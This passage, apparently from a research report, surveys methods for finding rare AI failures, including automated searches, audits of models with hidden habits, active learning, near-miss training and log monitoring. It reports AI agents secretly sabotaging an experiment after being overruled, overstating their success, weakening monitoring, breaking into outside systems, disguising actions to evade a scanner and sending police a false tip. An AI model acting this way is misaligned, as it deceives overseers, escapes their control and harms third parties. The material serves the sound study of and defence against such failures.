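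Some dangerous situations are hard for a searcher to construct, even if the searcher can describe them. For example, an agent might misbehave only after seeing cryptographic records that nobody can forge. Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal to let the searcher supply a description of such an input instead of the input itself.

### What automated searchers find

A searcher has trouble with rare behaviour because most attempts give no feedback. If one prompt draws the behaviour in 1 of 100,000 replies and another in 1 of 10,000, the second is ten times better, but ten replies to each will almost certainly contain no failures and look the same. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher describes a solution that borrows from importance sampling. A separate proposal model writes replies, and the method uses them to calculate a lower limit on how often the target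 model would show the behaviour. In the simplest case, where every reply *y* from the proposal *q* shows the behaviour,

log(chance of the behaviour given *x*) ≥ average of [log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *q*(*y*|*x*)].

The right-hand side can rise as the prompt improves, even when the target model still fails far too rarely for failures to show up in a small sample, so the searcher can tell which changes to the prompt help.

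Transluce has probably published the largest collection of failures from such searches. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) write in *WeirdChat* that unexpected behaviour has become harder to find as models have improved. Their automated searches still found more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour in six recent open models, with over 175,000 example conversations. Many of the prompts are ordinary. In one, a tired user asks the model Inkling how to clean grout, and it answers, then proposes an intimate encounter. The behaviour appears in about 1% of replies to some prompts and in almost all replies to others.

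Those percentages are *F*(*x*) for chosen prompts, not failure rates in use. This kind of search can find a prompt on which the model fails 1% of the time, but it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million replies to every prompt, because no prompt would trigger it much more often than another.

Grading errors matter more in search than in sampling, because search selects for whatever the grader flags, including its mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their first grader for self-harm flagged advice to put ice on the skin. They had people review each search's results and used a language model to revise the grading rules until the grader agreed with the reviewers. This problem should get worse as models improve, because real failures become harder to find while gaps in the grading rules stay just as easy to exploit.

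Researchers can measure how much automated searchers miss by planting failures and checking which ones they find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could question each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts at once, raised this to 58%.

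The misses were not independent, so running the investigator again helps less than a one-in-three chance per run would suggest. With ordinary chat access, the investigator found a habit concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17. Even a successful run leaves the developer with at least nine wrong guesses to check if only one is right. The investigator also knew that each model had something to find, whereas a developer testing a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

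Anthropic released a more general tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, one model simulates the users and tools in a long conversation with the target model, and another model grades the result. Testing an idea takes a researcher only minutes. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The second version came with 181 such descriptions. Most of the work of writing new ones is thinking of situations and behaviours to test, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). People's ideas limit the search more than the cost of computing does. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator the results of an earlier version of Petri, it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the animal welfare habit in only 37, down from 60. Overall, it did slightly worse than with chat alone. They attribute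 this to Petri's default situations, which cover a fairly narrow range and mostly involve chances for serious sabotage.

Another problem for Petri is that models can recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic rewrote the situations and added a filter for implausible messages, which together led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But the more realistic situations were also less effective at producing failures, because the opportunities to misbehave came later in the conversation and among more ordinary material, and some models overlooked them.

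People who use such tools patiently find the most striking failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented a research project in which an AI agent has objected to an experiment and its managers have overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It took covert action of this kind in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in 1 of 20 runs.

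The rate of 11 in 20 comes from one situation that the researchers revised repeatedly while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the story that would make that model fail. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. The study is good evidence that the model can behave this way, but it doesn't reliably measure how often it will.

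Failures in ordinary use can be duller and easier to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined nearly 5,000 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. The agent seriously overstated its success in 1.8% of them, for instance by saying unfinished work was done, and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. A developer with access to such sessions could find each kind of failure about once in every 55 by sampling at random. But in a separate set of sessions from Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and zero.

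### A better searcher reopens the supply

Böhme and Falk found that in fuzzing, each extra bug takes far more machines to find than the last. But Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox web browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Testers had seemed to have already found most of the Firefox bugs within their reach.

The increase came from AI models that read the code. Anthropic had started earlier in the year by using Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs. The model found its first serious bug after 20 minutes, and while people were checking and submitting it, the model found another fifty inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

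Mozilla then built its own system and later switched it to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the April fixes to that model's work on one release, and 180 of those were for high-severity bugs. Counting the other bugs it found, the system accounts for about 345 of the 423. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, and fuzzers had missed one despite testing that part of the code for years.

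This is possible because how often a bug turns up depends on how one searches for it. A fuzzer that tries random inputs might need centuries to produce a certain combination of events, while a model that reads the code can identify the combination as a problem and write a test for it. Some bugs were therefore rare partly because of how fuzzers search. Premise 2 says that no source holds down the effort of finding failures for long. Even if that is true of each searcher, a developer who keeps getting better ones may be able to keep the effort down.

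Even so, there are presumably many bugs that the new searcher is also unlikely to find. Mozilla says it has not found all the hidden bugs, and Mozilla (2026) lists new high-impact bugs that outsiders reported in the August release, Firefox 154. Some of them may be in code that programmers wrote after April.

Software bugs are also easier to search for than most failures of AI models, mainly because a program can check them. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. In the newer system, the model writes a test case and runs it, and the system discards the suspected bug if the browser doesn't crash or otherwise malfunction. This removes most of the false alarms, which account for most of the cost of each confirmed failure when failures are rare. No such test can determine whether a chatbot's advice was manipulative, or whether an agent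 had permission to delete a file.

Reading a program's code also helps people find its failures, but developers can read an AI model's weights only in a very limited way, so a searcher mostly has to guess at inputs and watch what happens. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that examine a model's internal workings helped the investigator less than the best tools for asking it questions.

Finally, the mismatch hardly arises in browser security, because attackers look for inputs that nobody would send by accident. Mozilla can reasonably fix every bug that an attacker might reach, however unlikely it is in ordinary browsing. Fixing the bugs became the new bottleneck. Each one still needed a careful fix, so more than 100 people contributed code.

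### Whether a model can find its own blind spots

Even if better searchers can find more failures, Ziegler and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that the obvious candidate, a developer's newest model, could find its own. A searcher that reliably writes descriptions of injuries that the classifier passes must have some way of identifying them as injuries. If the searcher and the classifier come from the same model, the developer could train the classifier to identify them the same way, and it would stop passing them. The failures that remain after this training are ones that the searcher doesn't identify either.

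The researchers tried to get around the problem by training two classifiers on different data and rewarding a language model for writing stories that the two classified differently. One classifier had to be wrong about each such story, but often its mistake was to label a harmless story as containing an injury. The language model also kept writing similar stories. The researchers dropped the idea without studying it closely.

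The argument is strongest when a model can't recognise that something is wrong, and much weaker when it can but fails anyway. In another of Lynch and colleagues' invented situations, a company founder asks an agent to send investors a notice that understates the money they are owed. GPT-5.5 sent the notice in one run, but in another it pointed out that the figure would mislead investors and refused. A searcher built on GPT-5.5 could presumably recognise the first run as a failure, because the model recognised the problem in the second.

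A grader can also have information that the model lacked when it failed. The record of tool calls shows whether an assistant searched for a museum's opening hours, and a crash shows that a browser bug is real, even if the model that found it misunderstood the code. People can also supply judgement that the grader lacks. In WeirdChat, Gemma 4 31B graded all six models, including itself. It could grade its own replies because people had helped turn each kind of failure into a list of yes-or-no questions, so it didn't have to decide what was wrong.

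Another safeguard is to use models from different companies. In Petri, Anthropic has Claude, Gemini and GPT models grade each conversation. This helps only when the models miss different errors. If all three learned a false claim about a drug from the same websites, a searcher could collect thousands of replies that repeat it, and none of the graders would flag them.

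## Choosing what to label: active learning and near misses

A developer with a million logged replies can't pay people to read them all, and most would turn out to be fine. *Active learning* is the practice of choosing which unlabelled items are worth paying people to label. The developer trains a model on the labels collected so far, uses it to pick the next batch, has people label that batch, and repeats until the budget runs out. Unlike adversarial search, active learning doesn't require anyone to invent inputs, because every item comes from an existing pool. If the pool is a sample of ordinary use, every failure in it occurred in actual use.

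### How a selector picks items

Suppose a developer is training a grader to recognise replies in which the assistant claims to have run a search that it didn't run. After 1,000 labels, the grader can estimate the probability that each unlabelled reply is a failure.

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the replies whose probability of being a failure, as estimated by the grader, is closest to 50%. If the grader rates a reply at 2% and a reviewer agrees that it's fine, the developer has paid for a review and learned almost nothing. Developers use similar reasoning in reinforcement learning when they prefer problems that the model solves about half the time.

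Selection by disagreement compares several graders and picks the replies on which they differ most. BALD, a version that needs less compute, runs one grader several times with random parts of the network switched off. If every run rates a reply at 50%, the reply may be a borderline case that one more label won't settle. If half the runs say 5% and half say 95%, the existing labels don't determine the answer, so a new one would help.

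Selection by predicted failure picks the replies with the highest predicted probability of failure. It suits a developer who mainly wants to collect failures, whereas selection by uncertainty or disagreement is meant to produce a better grader.

### What selection saves

Let *p* be the failure rate in the pool, and suppose failures are *m* times as common among the chosen items as in the pool. The developer then needs 1/(*mp*) labels per failure instead of 1/*p*. But to choose a share *b* of the pool, the selector has to score 1/*b* items for every item that a person labels. If a label costs *v* and a score costs *s*,

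price per failure = *v*/(*mp*) + *s*/(*bmp*).

The product *bm* is the share of the pool's failures that the selector picks out. It can't exceed 1, so scoring costs at least *s*/*p* per failure however good the selector is.

Here are the prices if a label costs a dollar, a score costs a tenth of a cent, and the selector always picks out half of the failures.

| Failure rate | Share of pool labelled | *m* | Labelling | Scoring | Price per failure |
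|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Random sample | 1 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Top 1% | 50 | $200 | $20 | $220 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top 1% | 50 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top 0.01% | 5,000 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

With *m* fixed at 50, the cost still rises a hundredfold when failures become a hundred times rarer. A better selector can offset the increase in labelling costs, but only cheaper computing can offset the increase in scoring costs. Scoring finished replies also doesn't reduce the cost of producing them. If an agent's rollouts cost $2 each, the developer would save much more by predicting which tasks will go wrong before running them.

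In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) made such predictions for a simulated car that had learned to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of varying grip. They trained a small neural network on the starting conditions that had led to failures late in the car's training. To test the finished car, they drew many starting conditions, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the car failed. Over ten failures, random testing took an average of 30,298 simulations per failure, and testing with the predictor took 24. The limit above implies that the predictor also scored roughly 30,000 starting conditions per failure, but scoring one takes very little computation compared with simulating it.

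In this experiment, only a few numbers described each starting condition, and the car had failed often enough in training to supply examples. Even so, the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs. Predicting failures from the text of a conversation is probably much harder.

### Failures that look safe

Suppose the assistant also sometimes says that it has emailed the museum when it hasn't. A grader trained only on invented searches might give such a reply a 1% chance of being a failure. Uncertainty sampling will skip the reply because that estimate is far from 50%, and selection by predicted failure will skip it because the estimate is low. Selection by disagreement will also skip it if all the graders learned from the same labels and make the same mistake. So the developer never buys the label that would correct the error.

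*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) measured this effect in a classifier for hate speech against religious groups. Such hate speech made up 1.34% of the training comments. The classifier started with 100 labelled comments, 50 of them hateful. All 50 targeted Muslims, so it had no examples of hatred against Jews, Christians or others. The researchers then used each of eight strategies to choose 1,000 more comments to label, in ten rounds, and compared the results with random choice over 25 runs. The table shows the share of hateful comments in a separate test set that the finished classifiers caught.

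| Strategy | Against Muslims | Against other religions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty | 10% | 2% |
| Disagreement (BALD) | 23% | 9% |
| Least like the labelled comments | 53% | 55% |

Uncertainty sampling chose 69 hateful comments, about six times as many as random choice would have found, and still produced a worse classifier. Part of the problem was that the classifier caught few hateful comments of any kind. The choices were also skewed, since comments about other religions made up 64% of the hateful comments in the pool but only 39% of those chosen.

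The most successful strategy, discriminative active learning, trains a second model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled comments least like those already labelled. The choice does not depend on whether the classifier rates them as hateful. Of the 101 hateful comments it chose, 94 targeted other religions. Even with this strategy, more than 80% of the comments the finished classifier flagged did not belong to the target class.

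Confident errors don't always persist. In the other experiment, the target was news articles about world affairs or sport, reduced to 1% of the total, and the starting set contained no sport. A classifier trained with uncertainty sampling caught 90% of the sport articles, compared with 56% for random choice. Silcock and Löwe suggest this task was easier because the classifier could separate the target articles well, so a few labelled sport articles were enough. Invented searches may be like the sport articles, since a tool log can confirm them, while manipulative advice is probably more like hate speech.

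Both tasks had target rates of about 1%, and a good AI model may fail a thousand times less often than that. At such rates, the developer may never find a first failure to learn from. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) warns that when classes are extremely imbalanced, uncertainty methods can use up the whole labelling budget before finding one rare example. Liu and Feng write that existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, whereas the ratio in self-driving perception often exceeds a million to one.

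One remedy is to pay people to search for the first examples, but that can create the same bias that misled the hate speech classifier. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous a search term, and articles that use "birth control" mostly discuss Catholic views.

A selector that favours known failures is still useful to a developer who wants more examples of a known failure mode. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (*Data-Centric Debugging*, 2022) started with 1,031 photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly. They searched about 950,000 images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for similar pictures and added those to the training data. Accuracy on 719 other photographs that the original classifier had got wrong rose from 0% to 29.6%. Adding random Flickr images of the same kinds of object instead raised it to 20.2%, so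 choosing similar images accounted for about a third of the gain.

### Repeating the prompts most likely to fail

Broadwater and Broadwater also used active selection to decide which prompts should get many replies. They tried to predict which of the prompts that had looked safe after five replies would produce an unsafe reply in a separate run of 150.

In their method, the developer first runs every prompt five times and trains a predictor on the results, using each prompt's meaning and simple features such as length and readability. The predictor then ranks the prompts that haven't failed yet, and the developer runs only the top tenth many more times. To keep the test fair, the researchers scored each prompt with a predictor that had not been trained on any prompt with the same intent.

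For Qwen 2.5 7B, 201 of the 493 top-ranked prompts (40.8%) produced a failure, 2.54 times the 16.0% expected from choosing prompts at random. In the second stage, finding each failing prompt took about 370 replies instead of 935. For the safer model, Gemma 3n E4B, the gain over random selection was 1.87-fold.

These gains are useful but small next to a tenfold fall in the failure rate. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. The predictor also did little better than a much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed. That rule's gains were 2.40-fold for Qwen and 1.68-fold for Gemma.

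The predictor had 771 failing prompts to learn from for Qwen and only 84 for Gemma, which may be why it did worse on Gemma. Two models can't establish a trend, but premise 2 predicts this pattern, because a selector that learns from failures has fewer of them to learn from as the model improves. On a smaller benchmark, StrongREJECT, the gains ranged from 1.25-fold to almost fivefold, but the largest gain came from finding one of only two hidden failures.

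Some of the measured gain may also come from grading errors. One false flag in 150 replies is enough for a prompt to count as a hidden failure. If the grader tends to wrongly flag replies to certain prompts, the predictor can learn to recognise those prompts instead of the ones on which the model really fails.

### The curse of rarity in driving

Self-driving researchers have gone furthest in choosing which moments to learn from. Liu and Feng coined the term *curse of rarity* for the difficulty these researchers face. Driving situations vary in so many ways, and dangerous ones are so rare, that most data contain very little information about danger. Liu and Feng argue that this is a problem whether or not the dangers form a long tail.

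The harm to training comes from noise. Let *Y* be the change that one training example suggests for one of the network's parameters, *μ* its average, *n* the number of examples in a batch, and *p* the share of examples that are dangerous. Liu and Feng assume that the changes suggested by safe examples cancel out on average. The developer could then replace those changes with zeros without affecting *μ*. They also assume that safe and dangerous examples suggest changes of about the same size, so that the dangerous ones contribute a share *p* of the average of *Y*<sup>2</sup>. Then

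variance without the safe examples = (*p*E[*Y*<sup>2</sup>] − *μ*<sup>2</sup>)/*n* ≤ *p*(E[*Y*<sup>2</sup>] − *μ*<sup>2</sup>)/*n*,

where E means the average. The right-hand side is *p* times the variance with the safe examples included, hence the millionfold difference when one example in a million is dangerous.

Dropping the safe examples removes noise, but the developer still has to find the rare dangerous ones. When dangerous examples become ten times rarer, *μ* also becomes ten times smaller. Under the same assumptions, estimating it with the same relative precision then takes about 100 times as many examples if the developer keeps the safe ones and about 10 times as many if the developer drops them.

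The millionfold figure probably doesn't apply to correcting a finished language model. Liu and Feng say that the assumption about size is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Ordinary replies can also be informative, since an honest report of one failed search may teach a model to report the next one honestly.

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated cars around the tested car to make it crash. At each moment, a safety measure estimated the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second. The researchers deleted the moments without danger and joined up the rest, which removed 99.3% of the time steps. The learning algorithm learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, but made no progress when trained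 on the full data.

The researchers then trained the surrounding cars to make testing efficient and used importance weights to correct the results. The tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary simulated traffic, and about once in 310 drives in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to a set precision took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes, presumably because the trained traffic increased the frequency of some crashes more than others. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report reductions of 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

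The trained traffic also worked about as well for a second type of simulated car, without retraining. This is encouraging because a developer who has to build a new proposal for every model loses much of the saving. But the method relies on calculating danger from positions and speeds, and AI developers have no comparable formula for how close a model is to lying in a conversation.

### Learning from near misses

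Feng and colleagues made testing faster but left training the tested car for later. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an announcement from July 2026, describes research led by Liu that uses near misses as well as crashes to train the tested car. In simulated tests, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes. If a near miss were as useful for training as a crash, each example would take about a thousandth as many simulated miles to find.

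A near miss can be more useful than a crash in one respect, because it shows a manoeuvre that worked. Training on both crashes and near misses improved the car's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track, although the announcement doesn't define the measure. Liu also describes a "seesaw problem", in which developers train a car to handle one problem and later discover another side of it, or a new problem. Near misses may help with this because they come from a wider range of situations than crashes.

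The thousandfold advantage depends on what counts as a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes a large study of ordinary drivers that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes, a ratio closer to ten to one. The paper proposes adding every event for which a model's estimate of the crash probability exceeds some threshold. A lower threshold gives more examples but less relevant ones. Confident errors are a problem here too, because a dangerous event that the model gives a low crash probability won't count as a near miss.

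Training on too many near misses can also teach a model that dangerous situations usually end safely. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied models that predict what a car's camera will see next. The training data for such models rarely include crashes, because the drivers who record the footage usually avoid them. The researchers gave two of these models footage from the last two seconds before real crashes, and the models often predicted that no crash would happen. A new model trained on 6,194 crash clips and ordinary driving predicted imminent collisions more faithfully and raised few false alarms. Near misses can supplement a small number of failures, but this result suggests that they can't replace failures altogether.

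### What counts as a near miss for a language model

*PolicyGuide* (2026) defines a near miss as a case where an AI agent completes a task correctly but changes a record without first making a check that the company's policy requires. For example, an airline agent might change a booking without reading the fare rules that happen to allow the change. In tasks that a standard agent completed correctly, 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail records lacked a required check.

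A second kind of near miss happens when something outside the model prevents the harm. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a system in which a second model checks an airline agent's actions before they take effect. In one task, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the booking software rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Nothing changed in the database, so the benchmark counted the task as a success. A more serious example is an agent that looks for a way out of its sandbox and doesn't find one.

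Near misses can reveal differences between agents that success rates don't show. On 40 retail tasks, each attempted several times, agents using *PolicyGuide* succeeded in 120 attempts that required changes, and agents using *PolicyGuard* succeeded in 117. In those successful attempts, 34.7% of the changes made with *PolicyGuide* lacked a required check, compared with 47.3% with *PolicyGuard*. These near misses also take little effort to grade, because a program can determine from the log whether the agent read the relevant record first. The program will sometimes be wrong, for example if the check wasn't needed.

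A near miss is a good substitute for a failure when both have the same cause and differ only by luck. Suppose an agent doesn't check the fare rules in a quarter of its booking changes, and the rules forbid 1 in 100 of the changes that customers request. If the agent is equally likely to skip the check whether or not a change is forbidden, it makes a forbidden change in about 1 in 400 booking changes. A developer who looks for skipped checks finds one in every four changes, and training the agent to read the rules should prevent the forbidden changes too.

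The developer should still test whether correcting near misses also reduces failures. The agent might learn to open the fare rules and then ignore them, which would remove the near misses and leave the failures. The best test is one where forbidden changes are still common enough to count, such as one in which the rules forbid half of the requests.

Even if the training works, it uses up these near misses. The agent may still misread a complicated fare rule or apply last year's version of it. A search for skipped checks would not find these errors, because the agent would have made every required check.

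## Deployment logs: failures that users run into

Once people are using a model, failures happen without anyone having to provoke them, and the developer's logs record many of them. Their number depends on use as well as on the model:

failures per day = failure rate × messages per day.

A service that handles a billion messages a day and fails on one in 100 million fails about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If the failure rate then falls tenfold while use grows tenfold, the service still fails ten times a day. If use only triples, it fails three times a day.

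Growth in use can therefore continue to produce failures while a model improves. If people write all the messages, the number of people limits that growth, but agents that work by themselves could keep use growing for longer.

### Finding ten failures among a billion messages

The developer can't use the ten failures until someone finds them. Reviewers who read 10,000 random messages a day would find a failure about every 27 years. Growth in use wouldn't speed this up, because they would still read 10,000 messages a day.

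An automated grader can read every message, and because the replies already exist, the developer pays only for grading and review. Suppose grading costs a hundredth of a cent per message and, as in the earlier worked example, recall is 80%, the false positive rate is 0.1% and each review costs a dollar. The grader would catch eight of the ten failures and wrongly flag about a million acceptable messages. The developer would spend $1.1 million a day, or about $137,500 per confirmed failure.

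Each failure would cost the same to find in a service ten times as large, because the cost of grading and the number of false flags would grow along with the number of failures. But revenue usually grows with use too, and the monitoring in this example costs only about a tenth of a cent per message. A developer who can afford that will keep finding eight failures a day as long as use grows fast enough to offset the falling failure rate.

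The developer may not need to find all eight. If the failures share a cause, a few confirmed examples could be enough to fix it. A method that catches only 1% of the failures would find one about every ten days.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of its own records for rare failures. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to review that many. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

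This search was easier than most because a model without internet access can't break into an outside system. The first stage could therefore discard 98% of the transcripts without judging the model's behaviour, which isn't possible when searching for manipulative advice.

Even so, an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out some runs that turned out to have internet access. The incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

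### Complaints, monitors and sampled review

Users can narrow the search by complaining. Suppose they complain about one message in 10,000 and report half of the ten daily failures. The developer then gets 100,000 complaints a day, five of them about real failures. Failures are 5,000 times as common among the complaints as among all messages, so the same grader and reviewers could confirm four failures a day for about $29 each. The real cost would be higher, because people also complain about many replies that are poor but aren't failures, and the grader would probably make more mistakes on those.

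User complaints reveal only the failures that users notice. The most common failure that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4, at 322.3 of every 100,000 replies, was presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicated that it wasn't. A user who sees only the reply can't detect this without checking the claim elsewhere. In 8.3 of every 100,000 replies, the model promised to work on something in the background and didn't. Most users will presumably notice that nothing arrives. If users reported only one in 1,000 failures of a given kind, a developer with ten such failures a day would receive about one report every 100 days.

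Some users also like the failure. A person who wanted help with a violent crime won't report the model for giving it, and a person whose delusions the model encouraged may be grateful.

Other failures harm someone who isn't using the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions on data and on their own web tool. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. In one test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

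Nobody complained about the false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

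Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts, starting in July. It first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, then for milder ones, and was still working through a larger pool when it published its report. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether such actions happen once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

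An automated monitor can flag failures that users don't notice or don't mind, but it may miss those that nobody thought to describe. In the Philadelphia test, the model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They didn't forbid submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for the forbidden actions might well have missed the false tip.

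A monitor that looks at one action at a time can also miss a failure that spans several. OpenAI found that the long-running model that posted its results on GitHub had, in another run, tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked one attempt, the model disguised what it was doing so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor has to follow the whole run to detect the problem.

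A monitor that reads more of the run also reads more of the model's reasoning, which can mislead it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three break-ins it had studied most closely. One kind, which relies on the model's written reasoning, would have caught two of them but missed the worst, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which the monitor treated as true. Anthropic reports that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour. But Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents, so this is weaker evidence about failures it hasn't seen yet.

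Random review is the slowest way to find a rare failure, but it doesn't depend on a user noticing the failure or a developer predicting it. The developer can also use it to measure how many failures the other methods miss. If reviewers find 20 failures in a random sample and users complained about only one of them, complaints probably catch about 5% of such failures. The developer can make this comparison only for fairly common failures, and has to guess whether users notice rarer ones as often.

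### Replaying conversations before a release

Logs record the failures of a model that people already use, but a developer can also use logs to predict the failures of a model it hasn't released yet. Williams and colleagues did this with the simulation described in the first section, in which a new model continues real conversations. They graded the new model's replies for known kinds of failure and searched them for new kinds. After the release, they checked their forecasts by applying the same graders to real conversations.

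OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Its forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

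The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes across all categories, including 12 of the 13 (92%) in forbidden content.

A developer could also make a forecast for free by assuming that nothing will change. On average, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than this no-change forecast (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

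| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

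The forecast for lying about tools was very good, and a developer who had it before release would have known to expect a threefold increase. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low: the simulation predicted a large drop, but the behaviour became about three times as common. A developer can't tell before a release whether a forecast is accurate.

These errors may be fixable. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any difference from real use had to come from the simulated software. Most of the largest errors did come from the simulated software. The researchers estimate that if they had simulated the software perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The figures in the table are not quite forecasts made in advance, because the researchers had already improved the simulation once after GPT-5.4's release,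 though before looking at its failure rates.

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely recognise the replay as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. If models behave better when they suspect a test, failures found in a replay should be closer to the ones users will see.

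But OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily messages.

New kinds of failure have to be even more common to be found. Williams and colleagues checked 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They assumed that their search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, but even then they could rule out only kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. They also report that replaying conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release, but this is one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

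Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, as the false police tip shows. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the tools and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

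### Grouping logged failures

A developer with thousands of logged failures still has to work out what they have in common. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) automates this for robots. For each failure, the system picks out the video frames where something changes, and a model that can interpret images suggests a cause. A second model sorts the suggested causes into groups several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list of failure modes. It then assigns each failure to a mode and sets aside any that don't fit.

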